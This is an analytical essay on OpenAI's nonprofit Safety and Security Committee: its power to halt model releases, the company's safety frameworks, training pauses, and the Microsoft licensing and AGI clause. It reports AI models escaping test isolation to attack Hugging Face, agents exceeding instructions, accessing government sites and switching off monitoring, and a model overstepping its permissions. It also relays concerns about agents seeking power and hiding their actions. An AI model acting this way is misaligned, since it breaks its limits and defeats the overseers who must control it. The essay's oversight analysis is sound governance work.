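3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could come about, what would prevent it, and how much risk would remain. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose others.
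4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision to release the model or hold it back. He may accept whatever risk remains.
5. The Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes", may review the decision and may demand reports from management. The board may reverse the decision or order a different course.

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability, which significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. A "Critical" model creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat, and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, making it the company's first model to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a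 person directing each step.

For such a model, OpenAI had committed to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 contains no such safeguards. OpenAI expected to update it before any model got that far, but did not do so in time. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI improvised Astra's protections, which included isolated test environments and tighter access to the weights. OpenAI could reply that it paused part of its work on Astra while it strengthened these protections, and that its commitment did not say which document had to specify the safeguards. But a company that writes a standard after its model has reached that level can more easily fit the standard to what it can already do.

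Nobody in the first four steps is independent of management. The chief executive or his delegate appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair for one-year terms, and can decide without the group's participation. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which is responsible for the tests, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. The committee is the first body in the process that the chief executive does not appoint, and he may already have made a decision by the time the committee reviews it.

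OpenAI has since described a process with more checkpoints. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outsiders. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and "overseen by" the committee. If OpenAI chose "may" deliberately, even the internal group's review is optional in some cases.

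### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The table compares the two documents, based on the text of the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

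| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own safety policy | Compliance with California and EU rules |
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from one incident |
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
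| Models covered | Frontier models meant for outside use, major agents used only inside OpenAI, and some models still in development | Mainly models deployed externally, and internal ones in some cases |
| If safeguards fall short | No deployment; at the Critical level, no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment until further measures sufficiently reduce the risk |

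Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. It notes that the promise to stop development at the Critical level is missing, and that OpenAI now only "may" seek outside input, whereas it had earlier committed to working with outside testers, at least when it judged this necessary and feasible. Those criticisms are fair, but the newer document is broader in other ways. A model that might help someone kill 200 people would meet its definition of severe harm but not the older one. The newer document also covers manipulation, although OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

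The bigger difference is that breaching the Frontier Governance Framework exposes OpenAI to penalties under California law, while the Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy that management can change after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and conclude that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise. Under paragraph 11, the committee could still block the model's release.

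### Approval right or power to halt

If the committee is still waiting for a test result the night before a launch, a power to halt would delay the launch only if the members used it that night, whereas the launch would have to wait if it needed their approval.

The public documents clearly support the committee's power to halt a release. It appears in paragraph 11, in Delaware's conditions and, as a power to delay, in OpenAI's announcement of September 2024. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework is consistent with this power, since management decides and the board may then reverse the decision. None of these documents requires the company to wait for approval before releasing a model.

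The case for an approval right rests mainly on paragraph 9, which is ambiguous. "Effective" may mean that the right has to work in practice, or that the committee in effect approves a release by choosing not to stop it. The right must also be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", which would favour the second, weaker reading if the Preparedness Framework described that practice accurately.

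Practice may have been stricter. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had often asked for more data "prior to final review", and that this had delayed models. Such requests could only delay a launch if the company was waiting for the committee to finish, which suggests that at least some releases did wait for its review, even if no contract required it.

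An approval right therefore seems likely, but its terms depend on the unpublished contract. The contract may specify which releases need the committee's approval, how long the committee has to respond, and whether silence counts as approval. The written consent may specify how many members must agree to a halt. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the written consent. In September 2026, it repeated the request and also asked for the contract's wording.

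### What counts as safety and security

OpenAI has not published a definition of "safety and security", although both the approval right and the ban on weighing profit depend on it. Paragraph 8 partly fills this gap by treating "all actions and decisions" that committee members take in that capacity as connected with safety and security issues. So if the committee takes up a subject, the company's directors must probably consider only the mission when they deal with it. The committee's ability to extend its remit this way is limited, because its members act in that capacity only within the authority that the unpublished consent gives them.

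**A model used only inside OpenAI.** In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing tests escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. OpenAI had not released the models, so a power limited to releases would not have helped. But the committee also oversees "model development", and paragraph 11 lets it require mitigation measures in general, so it could presumably have ordered closer monitoring of the tests. It is less clear that the committee could order OpenAI to stop a training run, because "up to and including halting the release" may mark the most drastic step it can take. The approval right is a better basis for such an order, because starting a training run is an action of the company and can plainly affect security. OpenAI's November post also supports a broad reading, because it includes research and internal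 use, as well as public release, in the committee's oversight.

The text explicitly lets the committee halt the release of a model that crosses no threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks that the Preparedness Framework tracks, so a model that was extremely good at changing voters' minds might cross no threshold, but the committee could still stop it. The committee might have little evidence, though. When a model's scores are low, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend taking no further action, and the process may end without a Safeguards Report. The members would then have to suspect a problem that the company's tests were not designed to find.

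**Harm to teenagers' mental health.** Suppose a new chatbot encourages some lonely teenagers to withdraw from their friends and, in a few cases, to hurt themselves. This is far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The committee would still have a good case for a halt, because Paragraph 11 sets no minimum level of harm and protecting children from self-harm is a question of safety in ordinary English. Paragraph 11 also applies to "AI systems" as well as models, which should include a chatbot built on a model that OpenAI released months ago. Paragraph 12 commits OpenAI to keep reducing "risks to teens and others" from developing and deploying AI, but it does not assign this task to the committee, so a lawyer for the company could argue that the attorneys general treated it as a separate matter.

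Whether the committee could halt a release over a purely economic harm depends on how the money is lost. If a model could help criminals shut down a payment system, the loss would come from a cyberattack, which is a security issue on any reading and is covered by both frameworks. A model that put half a million bookkeepers out of work by doing their jobs well is a much harder case. The damage might run to many billions of dollars, but the Preparedness Framework tracks only harms that are immediate or that nobody can remedy, and unemployment has remedies, however imperfect. The committee could argue from the mission that mass unemployment does not benefit humanity, but its authority covers only the part of the mission that concerns safety and security. If the release is an ordinary commercial decision, the company's directors may balance the bookkeepers' interests against the stockholders',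 and the nonprofit's remaining option is to replace the directors.

Not For Private Gain criticizes the mission-only rule for not explicitly extending to other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. The rule covers only safety and security, so its scope depends heavily on how those terms are defined, and OpenAI has left their definitions to documents that the public cannot read.

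### The word "safely" in the mission

The Conversation, an academic news site, reported that OpenAI had removed "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. The previous year's filing had described an aim to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 filing also omits the phrase about financial return and gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Critics saw the change as a sign that safety had lost priority, but OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, already used the shorter wording.

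The change in the filing does not appear to alter the directors' legal duty. A charity's certificate of incorporation establishes its purpose, which its tax return only describes. Paragraph 3 of the memorandum defines the mission as the one "currently codified" in the nonprofit's certificate and requires the company to have the same mission. The Delaware Department of Justice described that mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". The directors' duty to put the mission first on safety and security comes from paragraph 8 and the company's certificate, neither of which depends on the tax filing.

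The mission's wording could still matter in a close case. Paragraph 8 requires directors to ignore money but doesn't specify how much danger they may accept. A director who expected a model to speed up cancer research might honestly conclude that it would benefit humanity despite a small chance of disaster. If the mission required AI to benefit humanity "safely", her opponents would have a stronger argument that the expected benefits cannot justify the risk.

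Long-term safety is one of the Charter's principles, and the memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter as a guide to carrying out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the company's certificate, and OpenAI has not put it there.

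## What the record shows about use of the halting power

Zico Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026 is the fullest public account of how often the Safety and Security Committee has delayed a model. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee's requests for more data had caused other delays. He also said that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

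Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee does use its power. He was under oath, and Musk's lawyers would have gained by catching him in an exaggeration. Not For Private Gain, usually a critic of OpenAI, rates the company as compliant with this part of the restructuring terms because of his testimony. But Kolter was describing his own committee in a case where any sign of real nonprofit control helped OpenAI's defence, so he had no reason to understate its record.

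Kolter did not disclose which models the committee delayed, when, or for how long. A delay could have lasted three days while staff finished a test, or three months while they rebuilt a safeguard. OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, so both formal requests may predate the October 2025 restructuring. If so, they would be little evidence of how the company treats the committee under the present terms. Kolter's word "requested" is weaker than the California memorandum's "require", and "sort of formally" leaves it unclear whether the members voted.

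Six months before the trial, Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview The Independent published as *Who is Zico Kolter?*, that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. The public learned of the two requests from a lawsuit, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any figures.

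### Pauses in training

OpenAI slowed its own work twice in late summer 2026. The first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 18 August, in a post that Not For Private Gain quotes, OpenAI announced that "a significant number of workloads" would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

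The quoted passage uses "we require" and "we have determined" without naming a person or a committee. Management also had its own reason to pause, because the Preparedness Framework's rule on Critical models called for something like this even if the committee did nothing.

In late September OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models. It had just disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Associated Press, 2026).

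Two months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said this pause had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the essay is credited to Sam Altman, company president Greg Brockman and OpenAI. The essay gives the pause as an example of a safety decision the company had to make without knowing whether its competitors followed similar standards. This reads like two executives describing their own decision. If the committee had ordered the pause, OpenAI would have had good reason to say so, since critics had been asking for a year whether the committee did anything. However, the committee's confidentiality rule might have prevented this.

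Even if the committee had asked for the pauses, they would be weak evidence about the halting power, because both concerned training and testing. The committee's authority to order a stop is less certain there than for a release.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September is a better case, because the committee clearly had the authority to stop it. OpenAI presented the Critical rating as its own assessment ("We now believe"), and there appears to be no public account of what the committee decided.

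Allowing a release can take as much care as halting it. The committee's members may have studied Astra's safeguards for weeks and found them good enough. They may also have seen the evidence only after management had made its decision, which the Preparedness Framework allows. They had particular reason to examine a technique that, according to a report in The Information, a technology news site, makes Astra smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. Not For Private Gain, which cites the report, treats it as a rumour but argues that such a trade-off would be hard to justify after an incident to which poor monitoring contributed heavily. It is not public whether the committee examined the technique.

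OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In a 28 September statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its instructions and permissions, or for telling users what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to give up than earlier models, but evidently more prone to overstep its limits.

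Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press mentions the committee in its report. Jain's statement is compatible with several sequences of events. Staff may have found the problem and management shelved the model, then told the committee. The committee may have asked for more data, and management then decided the launch was not worth pursuing. Or the committee may have refused to allow the release. The first is the most likely, because the Associated Press attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised, and the person who explained it works for management.

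If so, the GPT-6.1 Astra case shows that OpenAI's management can hold back a finished model without a veto from the nonprofit. It doesn't show what would happen if management wanted to release a model and the committee disagreed. Management had unusual reasons for caution that week. OpenAI had paused its training only days earlier, Altman had publicly endorsed a slower pace for the industry, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI might treat a similar model differently in a calmer month, or after a competitor's launch.

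### What the company tells the committee

The committee is an effective check only if the company tells it about problems in time, the committee can judge them for itself, its members are free of commercial pressure, and the company follows its orders.

The Hugging Face incident casts the most doubt on the first of these. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had noticed the models behaving unusually as early as May but did not understand the significance. On 27 June the staff handling the problem connected suspicious activity to a particular set of tests, but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The company suspended testing after one of its servers crashed on 4 July, and resumed on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

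It is not publicly known whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. If it knew of the June warning and did not object, it needs better advice or different members. If it did not know, the company needs a rule that says when staff must inform it, because members can't ask about events they haven't heard of.

OpenAI could reply that its staff did not understand the warnings and so could not report the danger. It would also be unreasonable to message part-time directors about every odd result in a laboratory that runs tests all day. This defence is fair for a single anomaly in May but less convincing for a series of them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A monthly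 list of such events would have been short enough for the committee to read, and the pattern might have worried its members more than any single entry.

The complaint names both the nonprofit and the company as defendants and calls them together "OpenAI", so its general allegations about what OpenAI knew do not distinguish between the committee and management. It also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public information, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri disputed this, telling the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Even if the accusation is true, it is only weak evidence about what the committee receives, because companies often resist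 an investigator while being open with their own directors.

OpenAI has since said that the committee would oversee the investigation of the incident, which gives the committee at least one source of information. Pusateri also said that the company had created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. The framework should help the committee if its findings go to the members automatically, but OpenAI does not appear to have said whether they do. According to the Associated Press, the attorney general noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents in use inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If the committee relies on the company's reports, it would not learn of anything the company's monitoring failed to detect.

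### Whether the committee can judge for itself

Kolter is well qualified to question the company's tests because he researches the safety and robustness of machine learning systems, including automated ways to evaluate them. But even an expert cannot rerun a laboratory's experiments alone, especially when working part-time.

In November 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told the Associated Press that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, especially if it could hire staff. Ten months later he co-signed the Not For Private Gain report, which found no sign that it had hired any. The nonprofit had been hiring for other purposes. Jacob Trefethen, an experienced grantmaker, took charge of its life sciences grants, and Wojciech Zaremba, a computer scientist and co-founder of OpenAI, took charge of its AI resilience grants. Zaremba presumably has the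 knowledge to examine a frontier model, but his job does not include doing so.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, has described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization," which fits this hiring pattern. If he thinks of safety as the company's work, he is unlikely to press for a separate team to check that work.

OpenAI may have lent engineers to the committee without announcing it. They would know the systems better than newcomers, but an engineer who expects to return to her old team may hesitate to write that her colleagues' tests are inadequate. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish specific figures for the committee's funding, staff and access to technology, partly so that outsiders can see whether support grows after incidents.

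Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 was the clearest improvement in the committee's ability to judge. He has spent much of his career studying whether a powerful model will do what people intend, which is the question the committee has to answer.

Christiano gave his reasons for joining in a statement on 9 September. He expects that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without people. OpenAI has predicted it might have this capability within 18 months, while his own estimate ranges from several months to several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which could improve AI further. He thinks that if this feedback is strong enough, AI could advance more in six months than it has in nearly a decade.

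Christiano's second concern is how companies train their agents. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for achieving a high score. An agent trained this way might learn to seek power, weaken human control and hide what it has done, if doing so helps it score well. Researchers had long regarded this as a theoretical possibility, but he believes that recent incidents suggest it is more than that. A sudden acceleration would make the problem harder to solve and leave less time to solve it. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He says these numbers are his subjective beliefs and do not come from a precise model.

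Christiano joined because he thinks the company could significantly reduce the risk "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He wants AI companies to strengthen their safeguards, slow development where necessary, share evidence about risk and work towards common standards. He also wrote that the other committee members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leaders were taking these issues seriously, which encouraged him.

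Given these views, Christiano will probably ask harder questions about the next model than a generalist would. But he wrote the statement as he joined, so it describes his hopes for the committee and gives little information about how it works. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website, suggests that the appointment looked like public relations, since it came soon after the Hugging Face incident and about six weeks before the deadline for a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Even if that was OpenAI's motive, it does not limit what Christiano can do with his vote.

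He also proposed that outsiders judge OpenAI, like every AI developer, by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee doesn't yet give them much to verify, because it keeps its proceedings confidential.

### Who prepares the evidence

The committee's judgement depends on the people who test the models. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the preparedness team still exists, but as Constantin explains, both agree that senior staff now lead the work on separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says these leaders all report to Jain and still make up the preparedness team, while the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

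*OpenAI Report Card* counts preparedness as the fourth safety team that OpenAI has dissolved in roughly two years. It dates the reorganisation to just before the Hugging Face incident in July, but the Financial Times dates it to some weeks afterwards. If the later date is right, the reorganisation cannot have caused the incident, though it may affect how well OpenAI prevents another.

Constantin objects that no single team now has a full view of a model's risks. Some skills could be dangerous only in combination, for instance if a model is fairly good at biology and also good at breaking into a laboratory's computers, and two specialists might each report an acceptable risk. But specialists who work next to the researchers may notice a new ability sooner than a central team would. Jain can combine their findings but also speaks for management on releases, so the committee would be safer with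 a second source of evidence.

Outside assessors might provide one. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to OpenAI's researchers. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will look for signs that models might covertly work against their developers.

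Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than Altman promised in September, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo's terms show some of the limits. It will send six people for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

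The committee could learn a lot from these reports, but a public report may arrive too late to affect a particular launch, so it would be more useful for the assessors to brief the members directly. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September might lead to such briefings. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* explains that each company must designate an independent committee of its board to oversee its internal safety controls and evaluate the outside assessors' reports. The Safety and Security Committee would be an obvious choice for OpenAI, but it belongs to the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI might instead create a committee of the company's board. Neither Kolter nor Christiano would then be a voting member of the body that receives the assessors' reports.

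### Commercial pressure on the members

In November 2025 the committee had four members, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If nobody has left since, Christiano's arrival brings it to five, three of them company directors. OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rule. If a simple majority decides, Kolter and Christiano can halt a release only with the support of at least one of those directors, who are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

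Some members may have commercial interests. OpenAI listed Adam D'Angelo among the committee's members when Kolter joined in 2024. Poe, the chatbot platform of his company Quora, is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman hold shares in Cerebras, an AI chip maker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. If D'Angelo is still on the committee, a long halt could deprive Quora of a better model and reduce demand for Cerebras's chips.

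Such ties don't determine how a person votes. D'Angelo, for example, was already running Quora when he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. Some members also have no known ties of this kind. Not For Private Gain lists six directors with commercial links to OpenAI or its market, and the list does not include Kolter, Nicole Seligman or Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command. Seligman and Nakasone were both on the committee when Kolter joined.

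Even a member with no financial interest would hear arguments about competitors. OpenAI complains in its November essay that companies which exercise more caution can lose ground to those that don't. Management could likewise tell the committee, without mentioning profit, that if OpenAI waits, a less careful company will take the lead. This may sometimes be true, and the members would find it hard to test because they know much less about other companies' models than about OpenAI's. Shared safety standards, which both OpenAI and Christiano want, would weaken the argument by reducing the disadvantage to a company that accepts a delay.

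### Whether the company obeys

Kolter's statement that the committee met no pushback is the only direct evidence on this point. It suggests that the company has complied with the committee's requests, though how much this proves depends on what those requests were.

A record with almost no halts and a few unresisted requests for delay could mean either that the halting power works or that the committee avoids using it on important launches. Suppose OpenAI's staff know that the committee always wants to see how a model behaves when attackers try to get around its refusals. They might run that test early and fix what they find, so the committee never has to order a long delay. But if the members expect a fight over holding up an important launch, they might ask for a few more days on minor releases and let the important ones through.

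Telling these two situations apart would require a case in which management badly wanted to launch on a particular date and the committee said no. One of Kolter's two formal requests may have been such a case, but outsiders can't tell without knowing the model's name or the length of the delay. The pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra don't help much, since management seems to have wanted them.

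Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI disputed this. The California Attorney General's complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies before the Hugging Face incident. Neither accusation is proven, and even if OpenAI read its own policies generously, it did not necessarily defy its overseers. Management wrote those policies, so it can claim to know what they mean. It would find it harder to justify ignoring a written order from the committee to stop a named model, if someone outside the company knew about the order.

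### The annual mission report

The restructuring terms require OpenAI to publish a report at least once a year showing its progress towards the mission, and it could use this report to describe the committee's work. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that none had appeared, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one by the end of November, a month after the first anniversary of the restructuring. This may not be a breach, because "at least annually" does not clearly fix the date of the first report. OpenAI could argue that the report had to cover a full year and that it needed time afterwards to write it.

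The terms do not explicitly require the report to discuss the committee, but Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to use the report to disclose when the committee has delayed or halted a model, how the company informed it of safety incidents, and what the committee did in response.

Kolter's reason for silence in 2025 was confidentiality, which has some merit. Staff may speak more freely to a committee that does not publish what they tell it, and a competitor could learn from the details of a failed test. But OpenAI could protect both staff candor and test details by waiting some months and publishing only the number of delays, their length in weeks and the general kind of risk. For example, if OpenAI disclosed that the committee held back one model for five weeks over cybersecurity, competitors would learn very little, but the public would learn more about the halting power than it did from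 Kolter's testimony.

Not For Private Gain also wants to know whether the committee reviewed the contract OpenAI signed with the Pentagon in February 2026. Both delays Kolter described concerned models, and he does not appear to have said whether the committee has ever delayed a contract.

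## Whether the nonprofit can block a licensing deal

In 2023 OpenAI's rules forbade the US military to use its models, but the Pentagon could use them anyway. TechRadar, citing several OpenAI employees, reports that the Pentagon had a contract with Microsoft, which held a licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had decided to allow military use, and it offered the models through Azure OpenAI, a service on its own cloud with different policies.

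If OpenAI alone holds a model, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can keep it off the market by halting OpenAI's release. But a licence that lets a partner serve its own customers allows the partner to release the model too, even if the committee has halted OpenAI's release. The committee has no authority over the partner's managers, so it depends on whatever limits OpenAI wrote into the contract.

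### What the partner gets

Under an exclusive licence, OpenAI promises not to give anyone else the same rights, and the strictest kind also stops OpenAI from using them itself. A non-exclusive licence lets OpenAI sign up other partners. Exclusivity limits how many organisations can release a model, but it makes OpenAI dependent on a single partner. With several partners, OpenAI can more easily drop a careless one, but each new partner adds to the risk that one of them will be careless.

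It also matters whether the partner gets the weights or only sends requests to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI can close an account, but if the partner has its own copy, OpenAI can only object, sue or withhold the next model. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* makes the similar point that cloud networks are easier to cut off than edge servers (computers close to where people use them, such as on a ship). But OpenAI can be sure of cutting off a cloud deployment only if it controls the software there, and on Azure, Microsoft controls the machines.

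### The AGI clause, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft's licence originally excluded AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when OpenAI had reached it. OpenAI's Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's announcement of July 2019 offered Microsoft "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*), and OpenAI later explained the exclusion and the board's role on its website.

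On paper, the nonprofit's board could therefore vote to withhold its most valuable product from Microsoft, its largest investor. But Microsoft would have kept its rights to all the earlier models. The clause never gave the nonprofit a way to stop Microsoft from selling a model that was dangerous but fell short of AGI.

In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3. According to GeekWire, this was one of three partnership milestones that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified about at the Musk trial. OpenAI continued to sell access to GPT-3 through its own interface, but it could no longer license the model itself to another company. The licence left the AGI clause unchanged, but the nonprofit lost the option of bringing in another licensee if Microsoft handled GPT-3 badly.

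The last of the three milestones, Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, came with a new agreement. Willison cites a report in The Information that, under its terms, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The reported terms required the board to forecast profits as well as compare a system's work with that of people, as it would have done under the Charter's definition. A system that outperformed most professionals but earned little might not have qualified, even if the board wanted to keep it from Microsoft.

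Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI no longer had the final decision on whether it had reached AGI, because an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration. Verification would also have had less effect than before, because Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032 and covered systems built after AGI. Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity and, if the panel decided before the end of 2030, its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. These terms therefore ended the nonprofit's power to keep AGI from Microsoft, six months before the clause itself was removed.

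On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged. Two months later, they announced an amendment that removed both from their agreement. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider, although they normally ship first on Azure. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts at 20% of revenue, continue through 2030 up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes those words to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

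The amendment grew out of a commercial dispute. In February, Amazon's cloud business became the only outside distributor of OpenAI Frontier, a platform for managing teams of AI agents, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. In *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, Foley (2026) writes that Microsoft hinted that it might challenge this deal but took no legal action. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that Altman and Nadella negotiated the changes personally.

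The April amendment removed only the last consequences of declaring AGI, which by then were mostly financial. The nonprofit had lost more in earlier changes, though its original power may have been of little practical use. OpenAI had a commercial reason to declare AGI early, Microsoft had a reason to deny it, and invoking the clause would have started a legal fight with the company that supplied most of OpenAI's computing power. Still, the threat of invoking it could have helped the board in negotiations. The published terms give the nonprofit no replacement, such as a right to suspend Microsoft's licence on safety grounds.

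### Whether the nonprofit approved the changes

The nonprofit's approval is easiest to establish for October 2025. The California Attorney General's agreement not to object to the restructuring depended on "the approval of the Recapitalization by the NFP Board" (the nonprofit's board), so that board presumably voted for it. OpenAI announced the new Microsoft terms on the same day as the restructuring, so the directors could hardly have approved the restructuring without knowing about those terms. OpenAI does not appear to have published a resolution, so it isn't clear whether the directors considered the AGI clause separately.

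There is no comparable evidence for the April 2026 amendment. OpenAI's announcement does not mention the nonprofit, and the company probably didn't need its written approval, since Microsoft was giving up exclusivity and OpenAI wasn't selling anything. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the company had failed to get the nonprofit's approval for any of the six actions that require it. This doesn't settle whether the nonprofit approved the amendment, because OpenAI may not have counted it among the six. Most of the nonprofit's directors may have heard about the amendment as members of the company's board, but that would not mean they had consented to it on the nonprofit's behalf.

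David Schizer, the Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, told the jury that the nonprofit gave up significant value in the 2023 and 2025 deals without adequately evaluating what it received, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California. Schizer based his opinion on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume, and he estimated that he had earned at least $300,000 from the case. Microsoft's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that OpenAI could have had more money if the board had fulfilled its responsibility.

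That exchange was about the price of the power to withhold AGI from an investor. The power was also a safeguard, and a larger shareholding can't replace it unless the nonprofit can use the money to buy similar protection.

### The joint safety board and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was meant to stop either company from releasing a dangerous model too soon. Microsoft described the board in a 2023 response to a British government request about AI safety policies. The two companies set up its procedures in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", which would cover a partner's product as well as OpenAI's own launch. Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that had been through the process.

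Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified to the jury in May 2026, on the eighth day of the Musk trial. She said Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the joint board had evaluated the model, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

The test appears to date from late 2022. Fortune (2023) found a complaint posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 by a user in India, who said a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. If this was the GPT-4 version, Microsoft's customers were using the model almost four months before OpenAI released it in March 2023.

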